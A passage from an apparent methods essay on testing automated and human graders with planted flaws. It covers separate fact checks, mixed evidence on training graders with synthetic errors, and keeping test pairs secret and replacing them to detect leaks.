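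A separate fact check makes sense when a grader misses false empirical premises but does well on the rest. Zubeldia and colleagues found that tools helped when they supplied something the model lacked, as the cited papers did in astrophysics. Also in astrophysics, Claude Opus 4.7 with detailed instructions caught 79% of the planted numerical errors by itself and 91% as an agent that could run code. A program that looks up whether kidney donors need dialysis could help in the same way, but it wouldn't help a grader catch an equivocation on "interest".

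The evidence is mixed on whether retraining a grader on planted flaws helps it find natural ones. McAleese and colleagues trained their models mostly on planted bugs, and the models went on to find hundreds of errors in material that people had rated flawless, most of which wasn't code. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) planted errors in worked multiplications to teach models to correct themselves. The models didn't learn to correct their own errors, even though the planted ones covered nearly all the mistakes they made naturally. He and colleagues got their best bug detectors by training first on many planted bugs and then on a few hundred real ones mixed with a great deal of correct code. Leaving out either stage gave worse results. Doing the same for moral arguments would require collecting natural flaws first.

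If clean and flawed versions of the arguments get the same scores on average, and the test is large enough to rule out a drop that matters, the scores don't measure the quality of the reasoning and shouldn't be used to judge it. They may still measure something useful, such as clear writing, and a school could keep them if it labeled them that way.

### Secrecy and replacement

All of these decisions assume that the grader hasn't seen the test. Once the pairs and the answer key are public, they can end up in language models' training data, and a later model may recognise the flaw in the charity argument without following the argument. Paul Litvak, who wrote *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, published his planted errors anyway. He accepts that this makes them useless as a test, but he thought it more valuable to show how to make a new set.

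Keeping the key secret isn't enough if the unaltered version is public. Teo and colleagues point out that a system could find the original of an altered paper online and compare the two. The tester should therefore withhold both versions, publish a few specimen pairs that are never used for scoring, and check what the provider of an automated grader does with the texts it receives. Human graders need to return their booklets and not discuss them until everybody has finished.

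Even so, items become less useful with reuse, so the tester should replace some of them each time, drawing new pairs from the same cells of the plan. Comparing old and new items can also reveal whether the old ones have leaked. If a grader catches 51 of 60 flaws in the old pairs and 36 of 60 in new pairs of the same kind and difficulty, the gap of 25 points is about three times its standard error, and the old score is no longer believable.

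Training a grader on the test pairs spoils the test more thoroughly than a leak does. The grader may memorise the answers, and it may also learn the tester's habits, such as always confining a flaw to one passage, choosing from four kinds of flaw and never putting one in the first sentence. Its hit rate would then rise on new pairs by the same tester, with no improvement on natural flaws. The bug detectors that He and colleagues discuss often scored above 90% on planted bugs made in the same way as their training data, while fewer than 10% of their reports on real software were right. Anyone who retrains a grader on planted flaws therefore needs a separate final test set, written by other people with a different method and preferably including some natural flaws.
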